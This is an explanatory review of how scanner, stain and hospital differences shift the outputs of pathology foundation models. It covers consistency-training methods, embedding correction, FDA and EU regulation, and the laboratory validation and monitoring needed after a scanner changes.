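A calibration slide corrects for the scanner but not for the staining, so a perfectly calibrated scanner will still show weakly stained slides as pale. Stain normalisation can darken the images, but it can't recover differences that the scan didn't record. If the nuclei on a faded slide differ from their surroundings by only ten brightness levels, stretching the contrast spreads those levels further apart without adding detail between them.

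Jabar and colleagues compared how well one type of model found and classified nuclei with each of 11 normalisation methods. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on six others. The choice of method made little difference. The average score, which combines detection with the accuracy of the outlines and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.33 or 0.34 with every method. Scores varied far more between datasets, which also differed in magnification, tissue type and how people had labelled the cells. The comparison did not include a model trained on the original colours, so it does not show whether normalising was better than doing nothing.

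## Can training make a model ignore the scanner and the laboratory?

Colour correction leaves many other differences in the image, so researchers also train the model to give the same answer despite them. They scan each slide on two or more devices, show the model all the versions, and penalise any difference between its answers.

The penalty works well for scanners. In the largest experiment, models made the same prediction from two images of the same patient's tumour 75% to 91% of the time with ordinary training, depending on the foundation model, and 91% to 95% of the time with the penalty. The evidence is weaker for differences in staining. Methods that correct for the hospital without paired scans can also remove real signs of disease.

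### How a contrastive loss works

A contrastive loss rewards a network for placing two scans of the same tissue close together and tiles from different patients far apart. In the version that Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, developed in Oslo, the match for each tile is the same spot on the slide, scanned on another device. Five tiles from a different patient, scanned on the same device as the first tile, serve as negatives. The loss for one tile is

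loss = −ln [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(nⱼ/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity between the tile's embedding and that of its match, and nⱼ is its similarity to negative j. Similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The constant τ, here 0.1, magnifies the differences.

Suppose a tile has a similarity of 0.6 to its match and 0.7 to each negative, because the scanner influences the embeddings more than the tissue does. The fraction in the formula is then exp(6)/(exp(6) + 5 exp(7)), or about 7%, and the loss is 2.68. If training raises the similarity to the match to 0.9 and lowers the similarity to each negative to 0.3, the fraction rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.01.

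The negatives come from the same scanner as the tile, so any feature that encodes the scanner makes the tile more similar to them and raises the loss. The negatives also stop the network from giving every tile the same embedding.

The Oslo group also used a second penalty, the score loss, which is the squared difference between the model's final scores for two scans of one slide. The full loss is

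L = classification loss + λ × contrastive loss + λ × score loss

where the weight λ determines how much consistency counts compared with getting the label right. The foundation model stays fixed, and only the downstream model learns. Once trained, it needs just one scan per slide.

### The Oslo study

Henriksen and colleagues used embeddings from eight foundation models and 27,042 whole-slide images from 6,155 patients. The main task was to predict survival in colorectal cancer. The training slides came from 1,138 patients, and the researchers scanned each slide on two scanners.

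The test patients were 2,856 people from a British chemotherapy trial, with two slides each. A British laboratory cut one slide at 4 microns, stained it and scanned it. The other was 5 microns thick, and the Norwegian team stained it and scanned it on up to five scanners. The slides therefore differ in thickness, laboratory and scanner, and they contain different cells because they are different sections of the tumour. A patient with all six images has 15 possible pairs. Ten are pairs of scans of the same Norwegian slide, so they differ only in the scanner. The other five compare the British scan with a Norwegian one.

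The embeddings encoded the scanner. A linear probe trained on a different group of patients recognised the five Norwegian scanners with an accuracy of 0.986 (Hibou-L) to 1.000 (Phikon-v2). The next table shows how much the predictions varied, with and without the two penalties. Agreement is the share of patients who get the same prediction, good or poor outcome, from two images, averaged over all pairs. Score concordance is 1 only if both images give every patient the same score, so it also detects a constant shift in the scores. The c-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order, and a value of 0.5 is what chance would give.

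| Foundation model | Agreement, before → after | Score concordance, before → after | C-index, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 90% → 94% | 0.48 → 0.96 | 0.661 → 0.694 |
| H-optimus-1 | 91% → 95% | 0.68 → 0.97 | 0.692 → 0.699 |
| Hibou-L | 75% → 92% | 0.38 → 0.94 | 0.654 → 0.680 |
| Phikon-v2 | 82% → 91% | 0.42 → 0.93 | 0.654 → 0.678 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 85% → 95% | 0.55 → 0.96 | 0.662 → 0.680 |
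| UNI | 86% → 94% | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.681 → 0.683 |
| UNI2 | 90% → 93% | 0.44 → 0.96 | 0.672 → 0.697 |
| Virchow2 | 91% → 95% | 0.68 → 0.97 | 0.680 → 0.682 |

The agreement figures overstate how well ordinary training worked. With H-optimus-0, for example, ordinary training produced 90% agreement, but score concordance was only 0.48 and balanced accuracy was 0.547, barely above chance. Without the penalties, the models often gave nearly everyone a high score, so two images could agree just because most patients fell on the same side of the threshold. Score concordance is more informative, and it improved greatly with the penalties for every foundation model.

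The gains in c-index were small. The researchers report that all except Virchow2's were statistically significant, but they compared sets of 20 training runs, so their test accounts for chance in the training but not in which patients were in the test set.

None of the five Norwegian scanners was entirely new to the models. Two had supplied the training images, and the researchers had used images of other patients from all five to choose λ and decide when to stop training. The British scanners were new, and the scores for the British slides also moved closer to those for the Norwegian ones. This is encouraging because the training pairs differed only in the scanner, not in the staining. One reason may be that the researchers randomly changed the colours of every training image, so the colours in a pair usually differed more than they would have from the scanners alone.

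The study covers one type of cancer and one way of pooling tiles. Several of the researchers own shares in DoMore Diagnostics or work for the company, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the experiment.

### Which penalty matters, and how much of it

The Oslo group also trained models with each penalty alone. The table averages its survival results over the eight foundation models.

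| Penalty | Agreement | Score concordance | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0.53 | 0.670 |
| Contrastive loss only | 88% | 0.83 | 0.680 |
| Score loss only | 94% | 0.95 | 0.677 |
| Both | 94% | 0.96 | 0.687 |

The score loss accounts for most of the gain in consistency. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that small scanner differences remain in the embeddings after contrastive training, and later layers can amplify these differences again if they help predict the training labels. The score loss prevents this because it acts on the final output. Using both penalties gave the best c-index.

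*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, ScanGen, which used a contrastive loss alone. The researchers scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted mutations in the gene *EGFR*, which guide treatment. They placed a small trainable network between the foundation model and the classifier. The loss trained this network to represent scans of the same specimen similarly and different specimens from the same scanner differently. On 224 test specimens, the relative spread of the scores across scanners fell by 8% with Prov-GigaPath and by 69% with Phikon, and three other foundation models fell between these two. The AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034.

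The spread is hard to interpret because the researchers divided it by each specimen's average score on a scale where 0 means undecided. A specimen whose average is close to 0 can therefore have a very large relative spread even if its scores hardly differ.

ScanGen's results are more useful for deciding which scanners to include. Training with three types of scanner reduced the spread across all six scanners by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The least helpful combinations most often included two similar Leica models. A laboratory that can make only a few extra scans should therefore choose devices that differ as much as possible.

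Too large a penalty makes a model less accurate. Henriksen and colleagues tried 28 values of λ from 0 to 1,000 and trained 20 models with each. A value of about 1 improved consistency and accuracy. Higher values made the scores still more consistent, but very high ones reduced accuracy. This makes sense because a model that gave every patient the same score would have a score loss of zero. The best value for predicting survival ranged from 20 with H-optimus-0 to 150 with Virchow2, so developers need a separate set of patients to choose it.

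### Better ranking but worse decisions

The Oslo group repeated the experiment on a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The AUC rose with all eight foundation models. Virchow2 improved most, from 0.63 to 0.73, and its agreement between scanners rose from 80% to 97%.

But Virchow2's balanced accuracy fell from 0.602 to 0.564. The new scores ranked patients better, yet the fixed threshold of 0.5 was no longer a good cutoff. Balanced accuracy also fell with UNI and H-optimus-1. A team that trains a model this way should choose a new threshold afterwards.

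This test is also less demanding than the survival test. The 290 Dutch test patients' slides came from 21 hospitals, but the researchers scanned them on the same two scanners used for nearly all the training images. They had no tuning set for this task, so they may have chosen λ based on the test patients, which would make the results look too good. That the method helps is more certain than how much it helps, since a λ of about 1 also improved both AUC and consistency.

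### Retraining the foundation model itself

The Oslo method and ScanGen have to be repeated for each new task. Changing the encoder could help every downstream model at once, but it requires tissue images that vary in controlled ways.

Ochi, Komura and colleagues created such a collection, called PLISM, and described it in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). They put samples of 46 human tissue types on one slide, cut 13 neighbouring sections, and stained each under different H&E conditions. Scanning all 13 on seven scanners gave 91 whole-slide images. The scans of any one section show exactly the same cells, but differently stained sections don't, and even after alignment, matching points on them were typically 43 microns apart, the width of several nuclei. Two of the stains are deliberately extreme, with about 24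 hours in haematoxylin. All the tissue came from one hospital in Tokyo.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method published in November 2026 that uses PLISM to adapt existing foundation models. Training keeps the original encoder fixed and adjusts only added weights, equal to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters. Each training step uses tiles of the same 900 tissue spots under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each tile from one combination, the network must find the tile of the same spot among the 900 from the other. Since all 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, the network can't use either to find the match.

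The robustness index rose for all seven foundation models, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and by up to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. But the researchers measured the index on PathoROB, the same benchmark they had used to decide when to stop training, so the gains are somewhat inflated. Choosing among a few versions of a model in this way could account for part of Virchow2's gain, but could hardly produce one as large as Phikon-v2's.

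In a second test, the researchers left two scanners and three stains out of training, then checked whether embeddings could still be used to match the same spot across these unfamiliar conditions. Accuracy across scanners rose from 75–98% to more than 99% for every model. However, the test used the same tissue spots as the training, so it shows that the models can cope with new scanners and stains on familiar tissue, but not necessarily on new tissue.

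Better evidence comes from benchmarks that weren't used to train the models or to decide when to stop training. On 38 slide-level tasks, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. Probability calibration got worse for four of the seven models, clearly so for three of them. On a set of TCGA tiles, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Many hospitals in TCGA supplied only one type of cancer, so some of the accuracy that was lost may originally have come from recognising the hospital. The training may also have removed useful information about the tissue, and the SPECTRA study doesn't show which explanation is right.

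Filiot and colleagues had reported similar gains in July 2026. They fine-tuned ten foundation models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Five models appear in both studies.

| Foundation model | Original index | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
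| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Two separate groups reached almost the same values, so the gains are unlikely to come mainly from how SPECTRA chose its stopping point. Filiot and colleagues released two of the adapted models, which others can test, but they have not disclosed their training method or data, so nobody else can check the method or apply it to another encoder.

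They also report "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance. The overall ranking improved for every model, which fits that claim, but some other measures got worse for some models. Probability calibration improved for five models and got worse for the other five. One model, H0-mini, also did slightly worse overall on the benchmark of tile-level tasks.

Paired scans may not always be necessary. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead trained a similar set of added weights using strong random changes to the images, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting models. This costs much less than rescanning slides but has the same limits as other augmentation.

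### Correcting the embeddings afterwards

A simpler option is to leave all the networks alone and adjust the embeddings. ComBat, a method from gene-activity research, assumes that each hospital shifts and stretches every number in an embedding. It estimates both effects and reverses them:

corrected value = (y − α − γ)/δ + α

Here y is the original value, α is the overall average, γ is the hospital's shift and δ is its stretch. If the overall average is 5 and one hospital's values are 2 higher and twice as spread out, a value of 9 becomes (9 − 5 − 2)/2 + 5 = 6.

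*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* (Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues, 2024) tested ComBat correction on colon and stomach cancers from TCGA. For the colon cancers, correction reduced the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.96 to 0.51 with one pathology encoder. With an encoder trained on everyday photographs, the AUC was still 0.89 after correction, perhaps because the hospital affected those features in more complicated ways than shifting and rescaling them.

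ComBat's effect on other predictions varied. With another pathology encoder, the AUC for predicting a colon-cancer patient's race fell from 0.84 to 0.47, while the AUC for microsatellite instability stayed at 0.67. Murchan and colleagues conclude that ComBat removes the site signature and keeps the real signal. But ComBat removes any average difference between hospitals, whatever its cause. The researchers mapped the parts of some slides that it changed most, which included pen marks and folds, but also fat at one hospital and the loose connective tissue of the stomach lining at another.

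Correction also did not clearly improve results on patients from another collection. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.82 for microsatellite instability and from 0.60 to 0.52 for *KRAS* mutations, but rose from 0.62 to 0.69 for *BRAF* mutations. With only 104 patients, all of these changes could be due to chance.

Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat in their experiment with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis, where a correction should help most. For each of 48 combinations of foundation model, pooling method and dataset, they averaged balanced accuracy across all strengths of the link. ComBat lowered this average in 34 combinations and raised it in 14. It helped in 9 of the 12 combinations on lymph nodes but lowered the average in 11 of the 12 on breast-cancer types. In the worst case, the average fell from 85.7% to 77.2%.

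*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) presents SlideRuler, a method that does not require estimating a hospital's average. SlideRuler learns from paired scans how a change of scanner shifts embeddings. For a new slide, it predicts the shift in the region of interest from other regions of the same slide. This brought embeddings from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together. The study did not test the effect on diagnoses, so the clinical benefit is unknown.

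### When correction erases biology

Removing every difference between hospitals from a model's embeddings can make accurate diagnosis impossible. Suppose 80% of the slides at hospital A and 20% at hospital B show cancer, and training has given the embeddings from the two hospitals the same distribution. Any classifier that uses only these embeddings will label the same share of slides as cancer at both hospitals. If that share is p, the error rate is at least |0.8 − p| at A and at least |0.2 − p| at B. These add up to at least 0.6 for any value of p, so the average error rate across the two hospitals is at least 30%. If every slide at A shows cancer and none at B does, the average error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

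*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general version of this limit for any method that makes the embeddings from two places look alike overall, such as adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network tries to recognise the hospital from the embeddings, and the first learns to make that harder. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* takes this approach and acknowledges a "critical trade-off" between keeping the embeddings useful for diagnosis and making the hospital harder to recognise.

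If hospitals have different shares of cancer patients, embeddings that preserve the diagnosis must also contain some information about the hospital. A correction that reduces recognition of the hospital to chance, as ComBat nearly did, may therefore have removed some diagnostic information too.

Software can instead match the hospitals within each diagnosis, cancer with cancer and healthy tissue with healthy tissue. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that if the hospitals have different shares of each diagnosis, matching them this way is incompatible with making them look alike overall. Matching within each diagnosis preserves the difference between cancer and healthy tissue, but it requires labelled slides of both from every hospital. If one hospital supplied all the cancers, there are none from other hospitals to match them with, and no correction based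 on those slides alone can separate the effects of the hospital from those of the disease.

Paired scans avoid this problem because every scanner images the same slides, and therefore the same share of cancers. Pairs are less safe for teaching a model to ignore staining when they come from neighbouring sections, as in PLISM. A small gland may be present in one section and missing from the next, and training would then teach the model to ignore a real difference.

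Even perfect pairs can reduce accuracy if one scanner records less detail than the others. A model that has to give the same answer on every scanner can't use detail that only the sharper ones capture, a problem named in the title of *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* (2021). If a 20× scanner blurs the texture of nuclei, a strict penalty for inconsistency discourages the model from using that texture even in 40× scans. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) analyses mathematically how much accuracy a model must lose for a given degree of consistency. In the Oslo method, λ sets the balance between accuracy and consistency. A laboratory with one much poorer scanner may do better to leave that scanner out of the training pairs and use a separate model for it.

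## What must be checked before clinical use and after a scanner changes?

Training a model to ignore the scanner reduces the effect of a new scanner but does not remove it, so the model still needs testing with that scanner. Regulators review the combinations of software and scanner that a manufacturer submits. Each hospital then has to test the software on its own slides, and again when the scanner, the stain or the way slides are marked changes.

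### How US rules treat the scanner

The FDA reviews scanners and AI software as separate devices. Its 2016 guidance on scanners recommends that manufacturers scan a slide with patches of known colour, measure the resolution, test the focus on uneven tissue and look for stitching errors. These recommendations are not legally binding, and they concern images that a pathologist reads on a monitor. The manufacturer measures colour on the display, but a model uses the pixel values in the image file. Two systems could therefore both display the right colours while saving different pixel values for the same slide.

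The FDA limits which scanners a laboratory may use with AI software. In July 2025, it authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy slides to estimate how likely a prostate cancer is to spread or cause death within ten years. The images must come from an FDA-cleared scanner "with which ArteraAI Prostate has been authorized for use", or from a "510(k)-cleared scanner that has been assessed" under a plan the FDA approved in advance. A 510(k) is the FDA's usual route for a device similar to one already on the market. The label must also describe when the software may fail, for example because of poor image quality.

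At the time of authorisation, the only permitted scanner was the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, at 40× and 0.25 microns per pixel. Two other prostate products, Galen Second Read and Paige Prostate, are also limited to this scanner, according to the FDA's January 2025 clearance of Galen. Galen measures how much tissue a slide contains and how much of it is blurred, and gives a cancer score only if both values are within set limits.

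Even two scanners of the same model can lead to different results. The FDA's decision summary for ArteraAI Prostate, reproduced in Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, describes a test in which three US laboratories each scanned the same 52 samples five times on their own Philips scanner. For 45 samples, all 15 scans gave the same risk category. The other seven changed category at least once, including all six that the study had classed as borderline. For three of these, all five scans at the third laboratory gave a different category from the most common one at the other two.

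Two of those three samples moved between intermediate and high risk. In the main clinical study, the estimated ten-year risk of the cancer spreading was 6.6% in the intermediate category and 28.1% in the high category. A patient close to the cutoff probably has a risk between these figures, but the reported category could still influence treatment.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new FDA submission if the changed product passes agreed tests. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI devices dates from August 2025. Artera's plan covers additional scanners. For each one, the company must repeat the kind of validation it did for the Philips scanner, meet the plan's acceptance criteria and update the label. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or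 effectiveness, it needs a new submission. The public summary does not give the acceptance criteria, so outsiders can't tell how large a shift in scores the plan allows.

ArteraAI Breast, a related product, already works with one Philips scanner and one Leica scanner. Its plan covers new file formats as well as new scanners, according to the FDA's summary.

Scanner manufacturers can have such plans too. On 7 August 2026, the FDA cleared a new Leica scanner, the Aperio GT 180 DX, and new software features for an existing one, the GT 450 DX. Leica's plan for the two scanners covers only additional displays, which change what the pathologist sees but not the file that a model reads.

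The FDA cleared the smaller GT 180 DX largely because its light source, optics, sensor and image software are identical to those of the GT 450 DX. The same clearance covered a software-only update that added 20× scanning and an extended-focus function to the GT 450 DX. A hospital can therefore start producing different images without buying a new scanner, so it needs to record software versions and settings as well as scanner models.

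### Leica's quality-control software

Leica announced on 11 August 2026 that the FDA had cleared Aperio iQC DX, its AI-assisted quality-control software. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software helps laboratory staff find scans that need a closer look before a pathologist reads them. A technician then accepts or rejects each scan. The software works on H&E slides and protein stains, but only with images from the two Leica scanners. The FDA did not clear it for diagnosis.

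The table shows how well it detected single artefacts on the GT 450 DX.

| Artefact | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or clipped tissue | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Stripes from scanning | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Air bubbles | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| Pen marks | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Artefacts were far more common in these test sets than they are likely to be in routine work, where a smaller share of warnings would therefore probably be correct. If 20 of 1,000 routine scans had missing tissue, the software would detect about 19 of them but also flag about 72 of the 980 complete scans, so only about one warning in five would be correct. Checking those 91 scans would still be much less work than checking all 1,000.

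The software does not check for folds, dust, poor staining or tissue from another patient. For pen marks, it reports only whether a slide has any, so a laboratory can't use it to mask the ink. It gave the correct answer every time in the repeatability test, but Leica tested rotated copies of the same files instead of new scans. The FDA summary contains no test of whether the software makes a diagnostic model more accurate.

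### European rules in late 2026

In the European Union, diagnostic software falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Software for diagnosing cancer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer must show that the software works safely with its intended equipment and identify that equipment in the instructions. If a laboratory uses a different scanner, it can't rely on the manufacturer's validation.

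This regulation may change, because the European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. The reform must still pass further stages before it becomes law.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, control of training data and human oversight. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU approved a delay. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as most cancer diagnostics. In late 2026, the diagnostics regulation is therefore still a laboratory's main protection.

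### Why 60 cases can miss a shift

The College of American Pathologists' guideline asks laboratories to validate a whole-slide imaging system before using it for diagnosis, with at least 60 cases for a main use such as H&E slides. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart, and the laboratory investigates if agreement is below 95%. The laboratory should validate the system again after any significant change. This procedure tests whether a person can diagnose from the scans, so a laboratory that uses a model has to test the model as well.

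Sixty cases are too few to rule out a moderate change in a model's results. Suppose a new scanner changes the result for 3% of slides. The probability that a random set of 60 shows no change at all is

0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. The next table gives this probability for other rates of change and numbers of slides.

| Results that change | 60 slides | 100 slides | 300 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 37% | 5% |
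| 3% | 16% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |

A 95% agreement rule makes it even easier to miss a change, because it allows up to three changed results out of 60. If the true rate of change were 3%, the laboratory would pass the scanner about 89% of the time, and at 10% it would still pass it about 14% of the time.

Comparing the model's scores on both scanners can reveal a shift that comparing final results would miss. Suppose the new scanner lowers log-odds by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across slides. By scanning 60 slides on both devices, the laboratory can estimate the average shift to within about 0.08, so it would clearly see the shift even if no slide crossed the threshold.

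A laboratory should also add extra borderline cases to its validation set. In the ArteraAI test, all six borderline samples changed category at least once, but only one of the other 46 did. A set made up of obvious cancers and clearly healthy tissue could therefore miss nearly every change. However, a laboratory that adds extra borderline cases can't use that set to estimate how often results will change in routine work.

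### What to recheck after a change

The right comparison depends on what has changed.

| Change | Comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | The same stored slides on the old and new scanners | Old slides may have faded |
| Scanner software or settings | The same slides scanned before and after the update | Results also vary a little between any two scans |
| New version of the model | Both versions on the same saved files | Does not test the scanner |
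| New stain supplier | Neighbouring sections from the same blocks, one with each stain | The sections contain slightly different tissue |
| New marking habit | The same slides scanned with and without marks | The test marks must resemble the new ones |

Rescanning stored slides can't test a new stain, because those slides still carry the old one. To test a new scanner, the laboratory needs to scan the slides on both devices at about the same time, before removing the old one. If it compares new scans with files saved years earlier, fading of the stain could look like an effect of the scanner.

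The laboratory should then compare the scores and count how many slides cross the decision threshold in each direction. Suppose 9 of 300 slides change result, 8 of them from cancer to benign. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the scanner is probably lowering the scores. A pathologist should also review the nine slides, because the new results may be correct.

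If the scores from an authorised product have shifted, the laboratory needs to involve the manufacturer and may have to stop using the software on that scanner. It should not simply choose a new threshold, because the manufacturer's validation applies to the original one.

After a scanner change, the laboratory can monitor the share of slides that the model flags, separately for each scanner. Small shifts take a long time to detect this way. If a laboratory has 200 biopsies a week and the model normally flags 30%, chance alone will move the weekly figure between about 24% and 36%. A fall to 27% would be hard to detect in one week and fairly clear after ten, but by then the model would have analysed 2,000 biopsies. A change in the patients could also cause such a fall.

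Rescanning a small set of control slides every week can reveal a scanner problem sooner because the tissue stays the same. A colour calibration slide can show whether the scanner's colours have drifted. Neither check detects changes in how new slides are stained, so the laboratory also needs to stain sections from a control block regularly and run the model on them.

### Would pathologists catch the errors?

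Whether a pathologist can catch an error depends partly on what the software does. Galen Second Read analyses cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign, so if a new scanner lowers its scores and the software misses a cancer, nothing prompts the pathologist to look again. A ten-year risk estimate like ArteraAI's is even harder to check, because a pathologist can't see the correct answer on the slide.

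Pathologists may also accept wrong advice on tasks they can do themselves, which is called automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen.

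The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29 cases, the advice helped correct a wrong answer. Although the advice led to more new errors than corrections at this threshold, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI.

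The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the advice was right, so experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. However, some experts might have changed their answers on a second attempt even without AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure this. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

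The experiment provides only indirect evidence about artefacts. The model had learned from one breast-cancer dataset and made many of its errors on images from other datasets, so distribution shift was involved, but Rosbach and colleagues did not isolate the effect of ink, blur or a scanner. Experts might be more suspicious of advice when the image is visibly blurred than when a slight colour shift has changed the score. The task was also unusually hard by eye, so experts may be better at rejecting wrong advice about an obvious cancer.

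### Have artefacts harmed patients?

None of the studies or FDA records discussed so far documents a patient harmed because a workflow artefact misled a model. Most of the experiments used stored slides, so a wrong answer affected nobody's treatment. Only a systematic search of adverse-event reports and hospital records could establish whether such cases exist.

If a search found no reports of adverse events, that would be weak evidence of safety. Manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, but someone first has to notice the error and trace it to the image. A missed prostate cancer may not be discovered for years. To find the cause, investigators would need the original scan, the scanner settings and the model version, so a laboratory that does not keep these records may never learn that an artefact was responsible.
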